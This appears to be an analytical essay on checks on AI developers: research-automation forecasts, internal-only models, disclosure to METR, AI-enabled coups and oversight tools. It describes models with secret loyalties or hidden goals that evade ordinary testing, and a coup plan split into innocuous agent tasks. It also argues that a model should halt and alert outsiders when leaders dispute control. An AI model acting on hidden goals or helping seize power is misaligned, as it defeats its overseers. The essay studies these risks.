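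Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will overcome this weakness. The AI Futures Project, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down greatly. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI will improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's capabilities to improve fast, but they expect people and organisations to adapt much more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects.

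Overseers have more than a decade to catch up if Erdil is right, but about a year if the AI Futures Project is. In either case, some checks would weaken sooner, because a company can need fewer researchers before it has automated all of its research.

### Staff and investors

In 2023, all but 23 of OpenAI's employees signed the letter threatening to leave. With today's agents, a group that small could probably do more of the routine engineering than it could have then, but it wouldn't have enough people to choose and judge experiments. An agent's workday is worth less than a good researcher's, so the 3.1 to 1 ratio doesn't mean OpenAI could lose three-quarters of its staff.

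Partial automation concentrates leverage in fewer employees. Engineers become easier to replace when agents can do their work, while the few people who decide what to try become more valuable. A company can keep a few dozen people happy with equity much more easily than several thousand. Staff may also see less of what goes on, because nobody reads everything that thousands of agents write.

The effect on investors' influence is less clear. Successful automation should raise profits, and a company that can fund itself doesn't need to please investors. But automated research uses enormous amounts of computing power, so a developer could need more outside money for several years. Anthropic's share sale is a little like Frederick William's grant, since the company can spend the $117 billion without asking the buyers again. But unlike Frederick William, Anthropic has already promised several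 times that amount to suppliers.

### Models that never leave the building

Customers and regulators lose influence if developers keep their best models to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) explains why developers might. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company in-house than on sale. The model also helps build the next one, which widens the company's lead and gives it more reason to keep its models private. Releasing a model would show competitors what it can do. A company could therefore cut back its releases just as its models became most powerful.

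Stix and colleagues worry most that a model secretly pursuing its own goals might help build its successors and pass those goals on, or that a company might gain a great deal of economic and political power before anyone outside it noticed.

The prediction has only partly come true. Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models than the ones they sell, according to employees who spoke to Axios, but both companies still depend on sales to pay for computing. A developer would need another large source of income before it could stop selling its best models for long.

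In other industries, regulation starts before a product goes on sale. Stix and colleagues looked at the rules for dangerous germs, new chemicals, experimental aircraft and research reactors, among others, and found recurring requirements to assess risks, inform the authorities and limit access. They also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover use inside the company. California's SB 53 goes further and requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

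A summary's usefulness depends on what the company puts in it. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

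METR found this out because Anthropic gave it access, which no law required. Anthropic also kept the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, a fair one, was that the details could help other developers go faster. But the public has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing that evidence, and METR can't make Anthropic act on it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would give the evidence to people with the power to act on it, without giving it to competitors.

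Developers sometimes restrain their own use of a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then wrote new tests and added monitoring. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. Stix and colleagues propose that each company set up a board to approve internal uses, and that companies describe each advanced model to government agencies before their staff start using it.

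### Seizing power without accomplices

Nobody has ever taken over a country alone. People who plan a coup need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running, and any of those soldiers or officials can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

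In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' work. They describe three ways it might happen:

- A head of state or a chief executive openly replaces people with AI systems that obey only him.
- Somebody at a developer trains a secret loyalty into a model, and the army or a ministry later buys it.
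- A few people get sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

All three need AI well beyond today's, and they need somebody to give it control of weapons or vital systems. An army that buys from several suppliers and tests what it buys would be hard to capture this way. Seizing a country is therefore a more distant danger than seizing a company. A chief executive could ignore his board without an army if the computers kept running after most of the staff had walked out, and automated research brings that closer.

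### Could a model refuse in place of employees?

If AI takes over people's jobs, it could perhaps also refuse the orders they would have refused. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. In some ways a model would be better at this than an employee, because it has no shares to lose or mortgage to pay. If an engineer refuses an order, the company can ask another one, but if the model refuses, every copy of it does too.

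Every copy will also obey if the company changes the training. Developers already make versions of their models without the usual refusals, mostly for safety research, so a chief executive might use one of those. He could also divide the job into harmless-looking pieces. One agent could list who has access to the data centre, another could draft new contracts for the guards, and a third could change the passwords. A person who worked there might guess the plan, but an agent that saw only its own task might not.

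Refusals can also be mistaken. A model running OpenAI's systems in November 2023 would have had to choose between the board and the staff. If it had sided with the staff, it would have blocked the board's lawful check on the chief executive. It would be safer for the model to stop and alert a named outside body whenever the company's leaders disagree about who is in charge.

Someone independent would have to verify that the model would refuse. Ordinary testing isn't enough, because a secret loyalty might appear only after a particular signal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and didn't find the goal.

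An outside verifier would therefore need the weights and the training data. It would also have to confirm that the data centre was running the model it had tested, and repeat the work whenever the company changed the model. A government laboratory or a body like METR could do this with enough staff, but the company must not be able to cancel the inspections. If it could, the model's refusal would have the same weakness as an employee's, because the company could get rid of either one.

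### AI for the overseers

AI also makes companies easier to check. A regulator with 50 employees could use agents to read every log from a month of safety tests. A court could review millions of documents in days, and a small newspaper could search a leak that would once have needed a large team. Competitors can use their own models to look for faults in each other's products. In the illustration, this would lower society's costs and let it catch up.

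AI helps overseers most when they have the evidence but not the time to read it. It helps much less when the company withholds evidence, because AI can't recover what Anthropic removed from METR's report. Overseers also mostly get their AI from the companies they oversee. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI for the assessment, and that METR used it mostly to analyse data. A regulator with a public model would be at a disadvantage against a company with a stronger private one.

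Computing power is harder to hide than a model. Frontier training needs advanced chips from very few factories, and buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI has tracked some of the largest data centres from satellite images and building permits. An outsider can therefore estimate how much computing power a developer has, and a government can restrict the developer's supply of new chips. But satellite images don't show whether those chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next model.

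Governments could ask for that missing information now, while developers still need permits, grid connections and chips from others. For example, they could require a developer, as a condition of a grid connection, to report each quarter how it divides its computing power between customers and internal research. Inspectors could then visit when the share going to internal research rises sharply. During the visit, they should be able to use the company's best internal model, not just the one it sells.
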